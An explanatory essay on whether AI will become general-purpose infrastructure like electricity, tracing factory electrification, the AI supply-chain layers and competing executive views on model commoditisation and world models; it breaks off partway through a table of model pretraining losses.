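# Will AI become infrastructure like electricity, and what would that mean for AI companies?

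## General-purpose technologies, electricity and the layers of the AI industry

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that used to need human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or composing a picture. Most of today's systems are large models. A company trains a model on huge collections of text, images or video until it can produce new material of the same kind, then runs it on demand for customers. Economists and business people often compare the spread of these models to that of electricity. A few firms sold electricity for lighting in the early 1880s, and by the end of the 1920s it powered most American factory machinery.

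Comparing AI to electricity raises the questions of whether AI will spread through the economy as electricity did, and whether the term "AI company" would then stop distinguishing some firms from others. Cristóbal Valenzuela, the head of Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video, answered yes to both in October 2024. In *A New Media Landscape*, Valenzuela (2024) wrote that AI was becoming infrastructure "as fundamental as electricity or the internet" and that "the era of AI companies is over". Valenzuela expected "AI company" to become as uninformative a label as "internet company" is now that every firm uses the internet.

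Even if every firm comes to use AI, the term "AI company" may still be useful. It can mean a firm that uses AI or a firm that makes it, and the second meaning may still separate the makers from everybody else. Electricity followed this pattern. In the early twentieth century, many factories generated their own power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that between 1899 and 1909, 60 to 70% of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing ran on current that manufacturers generated themselves. Central power stations overtook the factories' own plants only after 1914–17, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). As the use of electricity became general, its generation moved from the firms that used it to specialised ones, so "power company" described a more distinct kind of business in 1929 than in 1899.

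Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that the greatest benefits of electrification came from productivity gains across other industries, not solely within the electricity industry, and suggests that AI could follow the same path. That may well be right, but the suppliers can remain a recognisable group wherever the benefits fall, and how much they earn is a separate question. To get from universal use to the end of AI companies, Valenzuela needs another premise, which the essay states as "Models are commodities." A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever makes it, so sellers compete on price alone. Even this premise may not be enough, because electric current is about as close to a commodity as a product can be and the companies that supply it are still easy to name.

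### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these three criteria in the mid-1990s, and the US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) defines the term in the same way.

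Electricity meets all three criteria. Its use became widespread. Clothing makers, textile mills and printers adopted electric motors first, because they needed cleanliness and steady speed, and by 1929 electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing. The technology also kept improving. Before 1885 a direct-current motor usually had less than one horsepower, but by the 1890s a single motor could drive hundreds of looms, and between 1910 and 1920 power stations became much more efficient. Electricity also led to inventions among its users. Once a factory no longer needed driving shafts under the ceiling, its engineers could run electric cranes the length of the building and change the floor layout.

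Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give most weight to the inventions that users make. In a passage quoted by David and Wright, they describe general-purpose technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". A better motor makes it more worthwhile to design a better factory, and better factories enlarge the market for motors, which gives motor makers a reason to keep improving them. The new products, skills and ways of organising work that users must add before a general-purpose technology yields its benefits are called complementary innovation. This work is slow and expensive, and people who did not invent the technology bear most of the cost.

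Technologies qualify as general-purpose more easily than the term suggests. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four criteria instead of three, and their long list of qualifying technologies included waterwheels, lasers and mass production. David and Wright, looking at lists like this one, worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. A more basic limit for the question about companies is that the three criteria describe a technology and its users, not how many firms supply it or whether those firms' products differ. AI could therefore meet all three, and we still wouldn't know how AI companies would fare.

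### How factories went over to electricity

The standard account of the slow payoff is the economic historian Paul David's short 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). David wanted to explain why the spread of computers in the 1980s had not shown up in productivity statistics, and he looked back to 1900 for a parallel. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes the main passages. The light bulb dated from 1879 and the first central generating stations in London and New York from 1881 or shortly after. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive.

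Devine's study describes steam-driven factories in which one engine turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and if one broke, all the machines in a room stopped. According to a retelling of David's article by HNN, a history site, builders stacked these factories on many floors around the engine.

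Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept every shaft and belt. When F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One of them drove 1,200 looms and another 500. The mill now drew its power from a dam upriver, which was convenient, but the weaving floor was unchanged.

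During the 1890s some manufacturers went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of about a mile of shafting. Owners could now stop one department while the others ran, and factories that made the change typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel or purchased power made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the savings lowered total cost by less than 1%.

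The larger gain came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the biggest machines. This made sense on a narrow view of costs, because separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor shared by the group. But the calculation ignored how unit drive could change the factory's layout and construction. With no shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant. Roofs could be lighter, factories could spread out on a single storey, and a change in one department no longer meant shutting down the rest. Crocker's 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports put the increase in output at 20 to 30% or more in many cases, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive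 Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times the power of the old system.

These were enthusiasts talking at engineering meetings, and the country as a whole took much longer. Electric motors made up 25% of factory drive capacity in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly four-fifths in 1929. Productivity lagged as well. David and Wright calculate that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour worked rose 28% over the twenty years to 1919 and 72% over the next ten. The delay was about 36 years from the first factory motor. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and puts it at nearly half a century.

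David argues that the change took so long mainly because the old factories still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam-driven building would have lost money by pulling it down, so the new layout mostly had to wait for new plants, and many firms built those only in the favourable investment climate of the 1920s. Architects and electrical engineers also had to work out the details for each kind of factory, and hardly anyone had the necessary experience in 1900. In addition, the real price of electricity from the regional utilities did not fall substantially until after 1914–17.

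The motor does not explain the whole surge. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and that industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. Electrification and higher wages reinforced each other, and I know of no clean way to separate their effects using the national totals.

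Critics of David's parallel between electricity and computers thought the two technologies had little in common, and David answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. The history is a reason not to treat slow early gains from AI as proof of failure. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, described AI's contribution to productivity as modest so far, as electricity's would also have looked in 1900. But the history is a poor guide to how long AI's gains will take. Kishtainy notes that computing took less time to raise productivity than steam had, and that AI may take less time still.

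### The layers of the AI industry

A mill owner who switched to electricity bought motors from one company and, eventually, current from another, and sold cloth to people who dealt with neither. AI also reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, which economists divide into layers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a policy brief by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, lists five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and applications. Four layers are enough to follow the money if training data is treated as one of the things that model makers gather or pay for. The descriptions below draw on the definitions in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

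| Layer | What its firms supply | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products that perform a task for the end user | Higgsfield, ChatGPT |
| Models | The trained AI systems themselves | Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance |
| Data centres | Computing capacity, with the storage, cooling and power that it needs | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure |
| Chips | Processors, memory and networking equipment | Nvidia |

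Higgsfield is an American service for making videos with AI. Its Plus plan costs $59 a month and includes 1,200 credits, enough for about 80 videos from the model Seedance 2.5, according to GenCost's price comparison *How Many Videos Do You Get with Higgsfield Plus?* (2026). A user who spends all the credits this way pays about 74 cents per video.

Higgsfield collects the 74 cents, but another company's model makes the video. TMTPost's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽*, an August 2026 article in Chinese, reports that Higgsfield trains no models itself and passes requests on to other companies' models, including Veo, Kling and Seedance. For Seedance, Higgsfield has to pay ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, out of the 74 cents. The rest goes towards Higgsfield's staff, marketing and profit.

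ByteDance in turn has to pay for inference, which means running a trained model. This happens in a data centre, where the model maker either rents space or owns the building. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes data centres as probably the largest input cost for model labs, while for a cloud company the data centre is the product. The data centre's operator pays for electricity, cooling and chips. It buys the chips well before a video is made, and each video repays a sliver of their price. Nvidia serves most of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which much of AI runs, according to an earlier paper by Gambacorta and Shreeti quoted in Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025).

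If the same user picks Veo, Google handles much of the chain itself, because it trains the model, runs its own data centres and designs some of its own chips. A layer is a kind of work, and one firm can do several kinds. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports a later study from the Bank for International Settlements that found large American technology firms active in every layer. Firms also invest in companies in other layers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and built OpenAI's models into its cloud service, and Anthropic runs its models largely on the cloud of Amazon, one of its investors.

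The layers differ in how hard they are to enter. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), chips and data centres need enormous capital and have been in short supply, whereas models and applications are more exposed to competition. Anyone who declares the era of AI companies over therefore has to specify which layer they mean. Valenzuela meant the model layer, in particular "companies focused on building better models".

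### Model-first and application-first companies

In the top two layers, it also matters whether a company starts with a model or an application. A model-first company first trains its own general models, then looks for products to sell. OpenAI, for example, had been training language models for years before it released ChatGPT in 2022. An application-first company starts with a user's task and rents, adapts or trains whatever model serves it.

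Higgsfield is almost purely application-first. It is also an aggregator, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface. *Higgsfield Series B* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that the company had raised $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation, and that its revenue run rate had grown from $20 million to $700 million in a year. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Higgsfield had not booked $700 million over twelve months. The figure also does not subtract what the company pays for the models.

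Many firms mix the two approaches, and Runway is hard to classify. Its first product was a directory of hundreds of machine-learning models, which makes it look like an aggregator. Valenzuela called it "an app store of ML models" in Sacra's *Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, on rethinking the primitives of video*. In the same interview he said that Runway had started as a company centred on research and experiment, which sounds closer to model-first. According to the 2024 essay, Runway's aim was storytelling, and it "had to work backwards" from that aim by building a research team that could produce the best models, then using those models to build the best products. By that account, Runway was application-first in its purpose but ended up doing everything that a model-first company does.

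The difference in strategy matters most when a rival releases a better model. Higgsfield can add the new model to its service, and it advertised a week of unlimited use of Seedance 2.5 to new subscribers before the model was available there. A company that depends on its own models has to train a better one or offer the competitor's model alongside its own.

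## The case that AI becomes infrastructure and "AI company" stops meaning anything

Valenzuela got round the difficulty of classifying Runway by rejecting the label. "Runway is not an AI company," Valenzuela wrote at the start of the 2024 essay, describing it as a media and entertainment company instead. Laid out in order, the argument that follows has five steps:

1. Every company will use AI.
2. A label that fits every company distinguishes none, so "AI company" will become an empty name.
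3. Everyone knows how to build good models, so no firm can keep a better one to itself for long.
4. Buyers will therefore treat models as interchangeable, and having a better one will stop being an advantage.
5. The next important advances will come from people who make new things with models.

Valenzuela leaves some of these links unstated, but supports the third step by arguing that the technical foundations are now common knowledge: "There are no secrets." This is plausible because a firm that wants to catch up with a rival can read published research, hire the rival's staff, or train its own model on the rival model's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling their best models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*, a June 2026 interview with Microsoft's chief executive.

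But a company that knows the method still needs chips, engineers who have built a model before, and training data. PetaPixel's *Runway CEO Compares AI to the Invention of Photography*, a report on the essay, cited earlier press reports that Runway had scraped hundreds of YouTube videos to train its Gen-3 model. A competitor could know exactly how Gen-3 works and still have to find comparable footage.

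### The camera and the research team

Valenzuela's main illustration is the camera, which led to cinema, television and eventually TikTok. Most of the people who built those industries were not camera makers, and they built far more than a better way to take portraits. Valenzuela expects AI to have a similar history and compares Runway's models to the first daguerreotypes, the early photographs of the 1840s. One new form Valenzuela imagines is a show that is generated as someone watches and responds to that viewer. Economists expect this kind of complementary innovation from a general-purpose technology. The example also makes the fifth step more specific by identifying the prize as a new medium, which a slightly sharper video model wouldn't create by itself.

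The comparison also weakens the argument. A daguerreotype was a single image on a silvered copper plate, and early exposures took minutes, so nobody could have made a film that way. Cinema needed more sensitive materials and flexible film, which came from people working on photography. Kodak, which sold much of the film, was a recognisable photography company for a century. If today's models are like daguerreotypes, much of the work of building better ones still lies ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Valenzuela's statement that "The foundation is built."

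Valenzuela's account of Runway contains a similar tension. It says Runway needed the best research team to get the best models, but a company that buys a commodity doesn't need the best supplier, let alone its own laboratory. The most charitable reading is that Runway may have needed research because it began almost seven years before the essay, when it couldn't simply rent a good video model, and that later companies can do without it. But then Runway should have had less and less reason to train models after 2024, and it kept training them. Alternatively, a research team might help a company see what a model could do for film-makers. That would justify the expense, but it would also mean that the team knows something the company's competitors don't.

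### An empty name and a worthless model are different things

Valenzuela argues that if every company uses AI, the term "AI company" stops meaning anything, and that if models are interchangeable, the value lies in applications. Either inference could hold even if the other failed.

The label "AI company" could lose its meaning even if selling AI models remained very profitable. If every firm used AI but one laboratory's models were far better than the rest, calling a bank or a bakery an "AI company" would not distinguish it from other firms, but the laboratory would still make a fortune from its models. Microchips are roughly in this position. They are in almost every machine, and the principle of the transistor is in textbooks, but only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips. Conversely, if only a tenth of firms used AI and all models were equally good, the label would still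 distinguish users from non-users, but competition would hold down the price of models.

When everyone uses a technology, naming a company after it no longer distinguishes the users, but it still distinguishes the suppliers, as the power companies showed. Databases are a better precedent for the second inference. In *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?*, Bersin recalls that Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others competed in the 1990s on the technical features of their relational databases (systems that store records in linked tables). Over time, Bersin says, it stopped mattering which database a business used, and attention moved to the applications. Bersin expects the same to happen with language models. Bersin also sells an AI product for personnel departments that can run on most of these models, and would benefit if they became cheap and interchangeable. However, Oracle remained a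 large and profitable database company long after buyers had stopped finding databases exciting, partly because moving years of records to another system is risky and expensive.

Even interchangeable models would not guarantee profits for application makers. If rivals can copy an application as easily as a model, application makers will have to pass the savings on to customers to compete. If computing capacity is scarce, its owners can raise their prices and take much of the gain. Companies like Runway will capture the value only if their products are harder to copy than the models underneath, and Valenzuela gives little reason to expect that beyond the hope that few people will understand the tools.

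### Altman's version, in which the supplier wins

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepts much of Valenzuela's reasoning but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about companies. At BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026, he said he expected intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water", which customers would buy from OpenAI "on a meter" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He added that every model provider's business would come to look like "selling tokens". Tokens are the small units of text, often words or parts of words, by which providers meter and price the use of language models. Fortune reported the speech the next day in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

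Altman agrees with Valenzuela about secrets. He thinks the recipe for capable models will become a well-understood scientific principle, short enough to print on a T-shirt, and compares it to the transistor. But he points out that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can still do things no other firm can, even though everyone understands the transistor. He expects AI companies to differ in their industrial processes, their training data and how well their models fit into customers' work, and perhaps most of all in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it".

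In this version, AI becomes infrastructure and the company that supplies it wins. The name "AI company" would mean about as much as "power company" does. Altman argues from scarcity. OpenAI has constantly run short of computing capacity, and when demand exceeds supply, a provider must either turn customers away or charge more. He would rather build so much capacity that intelligence becomes "too cheap to meter", a phrase he admitted had not quite worked out for the energy industry. OpenAI nonetheless plans to sell by the meter, which can work if use grows faster than prices fall, as it did for electricity for much of the twentieth century. But at very low prices, a supplier with higher costs than its rivals would struggle to make a profit.

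Altman was speaking to people who finance power plants and data centres, shortly after OpenAI had raised $110 billion, and "utility" is a reassuring word to them. His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out. Gizmodo also took the word as a tacit admission that AI would need government subsidy, noting that OpenAI's finance chief had once spoken of a federal "backstop" for its investments and that the company later retreated from the idea. That reads a lot into one word, since many utilities are funded by their customers. Gizmodo also reported that OpenAI had just dropped a planned expansion of its Texas data centre project over financing. This is more damaging, because a company whose main advantage is capacity has to be able to pay for it.

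### Nadella and Li on applications

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants to prevent the future that Altman describes. In the June interview, Nadella told The Wall Street Journal that the public would not tolerate a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He wants each firm to build up "token capital", meaning its own AI capability, alongside its staff's knowledge. The firm would use many models at different prices, all improving "inside of a machine you control". On this view, a company's accumulated knowledge makes it distinctive, and it should guard that knowledge so that the model makers cannot turn the company into a commodity.

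Microsoft has an interest in cheap models because they make its cloud computing and office software more attractive. The Journal reported that Microsoft, lacking a competitive frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), had joined the companies "trying to turn models into commodities". It had released a set of low-cost models, let users of its Copilot Cowork agent choose among several models, and was considering whether to host a version of DeepSeek. This supports the view that models can become interchangeable, but it also counts against Valenzuela's claim that they already are, because Microsoft was still spending money in 2026 to make them so.

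Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, has argued for applications longer than either. In November 2023, he called the constant rebuilding of foundation models "an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports that at a conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, Li urged Chinese developers to compete in applications instead of model technology. But in the same speech he said that closed models, whose owners keep the parameters private, were more powerful than open ones of similar size. His case for applications therefore never required models to be interchangeable, because a better model can be worth having and still be useless without applications.

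Li was still making the case in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, when he divided AI into four layers, from chips up to applications, and placed its final value in applications, according to 东方财富网's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层* (2026). This is hard to dispute, but it settles little about AI companies. The final value of electricity also lies in its uses, such as lighting and machinery, and power companies still charge for supplying it. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) reports that Li also conceded that most companies had not yet seen meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI, and that he blamed this partly on how firms organise their work. Meanwhile, spending on infrastructure was heavy and token use was rising, so suppliers were making money from AI before most of their customers had gained much from it.

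Baidu, like Runway, keeps building models. 赵 (2026) reported in *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型* that five days before the Shenzhen speech, Li promised to keep investing in more advanced foundation models. The same day, Baidu released two models for particular uses, one of which it had first developed for its own search engine. Li evidently believes that designing a model around an application gives Baidu something it could not get by renting one.

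### A kilowatt-hour and a token

All these positions compare AI to electricity, so it matters how far the comparison holds. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, argues that tokens are becoming a commodity like the kilowatt-hour, which is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour. The paper proposes a futures market in tokens, where buyers could fix a price in advance. Some of the table's entries come from Xing's comparison.

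| Property | Kilowatt-hour | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The same from every power station | Depends on the model that produces it |
| Specification | Fixed by physics | Changes from model to model |
| Delivery | Usually one local network of wires | Over the internet, from many providers |
| Price | Often regulated, at least for the wires | Set by the provider |
| Storage | Difficult and costly | None for capacity, easy for finished output |
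| Substitutes | Own generation, other fuels | Rival models, self-run models, ordinary software, people |

Differences in quality are the strongest objection to the claim that models are commodities. A lamp works equally well on power from a dam or a coal plant, but a large model may solve a problem that a small one cannot, even if their tokens look identical on the bill. Altman made the same point when he explained that the price of tokens would depend on the model's size and how much reasoning it did. Xing replies that tokens "of equivalent capability" are interchangeable, much as oil markets cope with different grades of crude. But the dispute is about whether models are equivalent, and the answer may vary by task. Xing also says that prices for supposedly equivalent tokens can differ more than tenfold, which would be strange if buyers saw no difference.

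The unstable specification is more of a problem for Altman's meter. When a household buys a more efficient lamp, it uses less electricity, but the kilowatt-hour stays the same. An AI company both counts the tokens and designs the model that determines how many tokens an answer takes. Altman told the summit that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4. Customers presumably care about the answer, and they can't learn much from a token count about how many answers they are getting. Li similarly argued in May 2026 that token consumption measures only computing cost, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026). Li preferred to count the AI agents in use each day, although that number wouldn't show whether the agents did anything useful either.

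Customers also have trouble checking their metered bills. A model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens, for instance by writing a long word as one token or as two shorter ones. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) explains that two users who send the same prompt to the same model and receive identical text can therefore pay different amounts. The provider also counts the tokens. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a procedure that would let a provider significantly overstate the number of tokens without raising suspicion, at a cost below the extra revenue. They did not catch any company doing this. They propose charging in proportion to the number of characters, which removes the gain from misreporting. Altman's version could survive that change, since customers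 would still pay according to how much they use.

Model providers also lack an electric utility's local network, which matters more. That network traditionally secured the utility's position, because a second set of poles and cables along the same street would waste money. A model provider's customers can reach a competitor over the same internet connection, though they may have to adapt their software. OpenAI's data centres are more like power stations, which often have to compete. Xing dates the opening of electricity markets to the 1990s, beginning with the Nordic exchange Nord Pool in 1993. A generator in such a market can do well by having low costs or by having capacity when others run short, but it cannot count on keeping the customers in its district.

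American regulators typically set prices that let a utility cover its approved costs and earn a return. This limits the utility's profits but makes it much safer to borrow for a plant that will take decades to pay off. Model providers set their own prices, so they can earn far more than a regulated utility if demand outruns supply, but nobody guarantees that they will recover their costs if it doesn't. This weakens the reassuring part of Altman's comparison but not the hopeful part. It matters less for Valenzuela's version, except that no regulator protects application companies from a sudden rise in token prices.

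AI tokens are most like electricity in that unused capacity can't be saved for later, whether in a data centre or a turbine. Xing infers that token prices could one day jump as electricity prices do, because demand can surge within days while a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. In Xing's simulations of such a surge, futures contracts reduced the swings in application companies' computing costs by 62 to 78%, though the market is hypothetical and the result depends on Xing's assumptions. Application companies that rent their models are still exposed, since a shortage may shift their profits to whoever owns the chips. Unlike electricity, however, a model's output can be reused. A business can save a translation or a piece of software and use it a thousand times without buying more tokens.

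The availability of substitutes supports Valenzuela and Nadella's view over Altman's. A customer can switch to a rival or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Bersin lists free models from DeepSeek, Mistral and IBM among the alternatives. Altman told the summit that China led in offering the cheapest use of models about two generations behind the best, and for many tasks an older model may be good enough. Factories in 1900 could similarly generate their own power, but most eventually stopped as central stations became cheaper. Large data centres may likewise be cheaper than a company's own machines. But a firm that runs an open-weight model in a rented data centre pays the owner of the chips and nothing to the model's developer. AI could therefore become infrastructure, as Altman expects, without OpenAI being the company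 that customers pay for using it.

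## The case that research keeps opening new kinds of AI

Customers can replace a rented model with an open-weight one if they are content with what the open model can do. Once electricity suppliers had settled on voltages and frequencies, a factory that changed power stations got the same current as before, so buyers rarely had to think about it. AI's capabilities, however, are still changing. Some researchers and founders conclude that whoever finds the next method will sell something nobody else has, and that its buyers will easily tell AI companies from other firms.

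Electrical technology was also unsettled at first. In the late 1880s, Edison's companies sold direct current and Westinghouse sold alternating current, which was much cheaper to send over long distances, so it mattered which inventions a supplier owned. But General Electric, the successor to Edison's business, soon adopted alternating current too, and in 1896 it and Westinghouse agreed to share patents. A company that invents a new kind of AI may also keep its advantage only briefly.

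### Who expects new methods, and why

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), argued that AI progress again depends on research in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that researchers tried out ideas from 2012 to 2020, and that from 2020 to 2025 companies mostly made the same kind of model larger because more data and computing power reliably improved it. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. "So it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," he said. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

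Sutskever thinks scaling left the industry with "more companies than ideas", all following one recipe, and he says rival models are similar because they were trained on the same data. A firm with a different idea might not need the largest budget to prove it. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Sutskever's own company, SSI, depends on this argument being right, since it had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors. He concedes that computing power becomes a big advantage when everyone uses the same method.

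Other founders expect the next kind of AI to come from video and other observations of the world. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, co-founded World Labs. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start AMI Labs. Both companies work on world models, which predict how a scene changes in response to actions and so can be steered while they run. LeCun favours models that predict an abstract description of what happens next, whereas World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents a model that generates the picture itself.

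Runway's co-founder Anastasis Germanidis made a similar bet in December 2023, ten months before Valenzuela declared the foundation built. In *Introducing General World Models*, he predicted that the next major advance would come from "systems that understand the visual world and its dynamics". In May 2026 he added that language models distil what people already know, and that going further requires less biased data, according to 钛媒体's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*, a Chinese article on the company's revenue. The idea is that people write down only part of what they see, while a video of a glass falling off a table also captures how glass breaks.

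People also choose what to film, so video has its own biases. Language models have already gone beyond existing knowledge in at least one field. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result counts against the limit that Germanidis puts on language models, but it supports the broader argument that what AI can do is still changing, since a year earlier no customer could have bought a model that could do this.

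### From finished clips to worlds that respond

Video generation has gone through two changes of method that show what a new kind of AI can mean for a product. Most video generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to real clips and the model learns to recover the originals. To make a new clip, the generator starts with pure noise in every frame and removes a little from all the frames together, over dozens of steps. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, and each step revises all 120. In symbols, the model draws the frames x₁ to x_T jointly, given a prompt c:

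p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | c)

Because every frame influences every other, the model can adjust the start of a throw to fit where the ball lands. But nobody can watch the first frame until the model has finished the whole clip. *Solaris*, a paper from Runway (Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues, 2026), puts the wait at seconds or minutes per clip, which is fine for a film-maker but far too long for a game.

Video generators next gained sound. Early ones made silent clips, so users had to add speech and footsteps with other tools and line them up with the picture. Newer models generate sound and picture together, so the voice can follow the lips. This made the clips much more useful, but users still had to wait for a finished clip.

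World models that work frame by frame remove the wait. The model generates one frame, shows it, and uses it together with the user's latest action to generate the next:

p(x_t | x_{t−k}, …, x_{t−1}, a_t, c)

Here a_t is the action and k is the number of earlier frames the model still has in memory. The next frame does not exist yet when the user acts, so the action can change it. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* describes this as the main difference between ordinary video generators and GWM-1, Runway's first general world model, released in December 2025.

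Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents the successor, which generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames a second. The user supplies an opening image and describes the scene, its characters and its rules, such as gravity. The user then moves the camera and types instructions for events such as a sword stroke or a flood. Typing is too slow for play, so Runway's demonstration ties keys and mouse buttons to prepared instructions.

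At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Runway's system for animated talking characters takes 37, according to Runway's *Research Papers*, which leaves little to spare. A model that needs dozens of steps per frame can't keep up. Alaluf and colleagues describe how they converted Gen-4.5, a Runway clip generator, in three stages:

1. They retrained it so that each frame depended only on earlier ones.
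2. They distilled it, which here means training it to do in a few steps what had taken dozens.
3. They trained the fast version on its own output.

A company needs the parameters of a good clip generator to do this. A company that only rents a generator over the internet doesn't have them, but it could start from an open-weight model.

The third stage trains the model on its own output because errors build up. A clip generator can revise any frame until the clip is finished, but a real-time model can't change a frame the player has already seen. If a brick wall comes out slightly blurred, the model uses that blurred wall to generate the next frame, which may come out blurrier still. A model trained only on real footage has had no practice in correcting its own errors. One minute of play takes 1,440 frames, so if each frame kept 99.9% of the quality of the one before (an invented figure),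 only about 24% would remain after a minute. The third stage gives the model that practice, but Runway acknowledges that very quick camera turns can still degrade detail and geometry.

Memory is a separate weakness. GWM Worlds 2 keeps only a sliding window of recent frames, so when a player turns back to a place that appeared only in older frames, the model may have to generate it from scratch. In Oasis, an earlier real-time world from the start-ups Decart and Etched, players sometimes turned around and found themselves somewhere else, according to The Decoder's *Runway unveils first General World Model alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades*.

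Solaris applies the frame-by-frame method to software. It draws the whole screen as a video, without the code that programmers normally write to determine what each button does. When a shopper drags a shirt onto a picture of herself, the following frames show her wearing it. A language model determines what the drag should mean and the video model draws the result, so the new kind of AI still depends on the older kind.

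Alaluf and colleagues asked 250 people to compare Solaris with interfaces that the language model Claude Opus 5 coded from the same starting images, across 30 interactions. Participants preferred Solaris for following the instruction in 62% of comparisons and the coded version in 25%. For natural behaviour, they preferred Solaris in 72% and the coded version in 21%. Runway ran this test on its own product, and the test included floating objects and camera movements, which suit a video model better than tax forms do. Solaris still can't reliably keep text stable and legible, which rules it out for most office software. But it is a different product from a video clip, and improving the picture quality of clip generators would never have led to it.

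### What drove progress in language models

Language models have changed in a similar way. Until about 2024, progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew attention to a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers then used the same method to train agents, which carry out long tasks by searching the web or writing and running code.

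Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the article, lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

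| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
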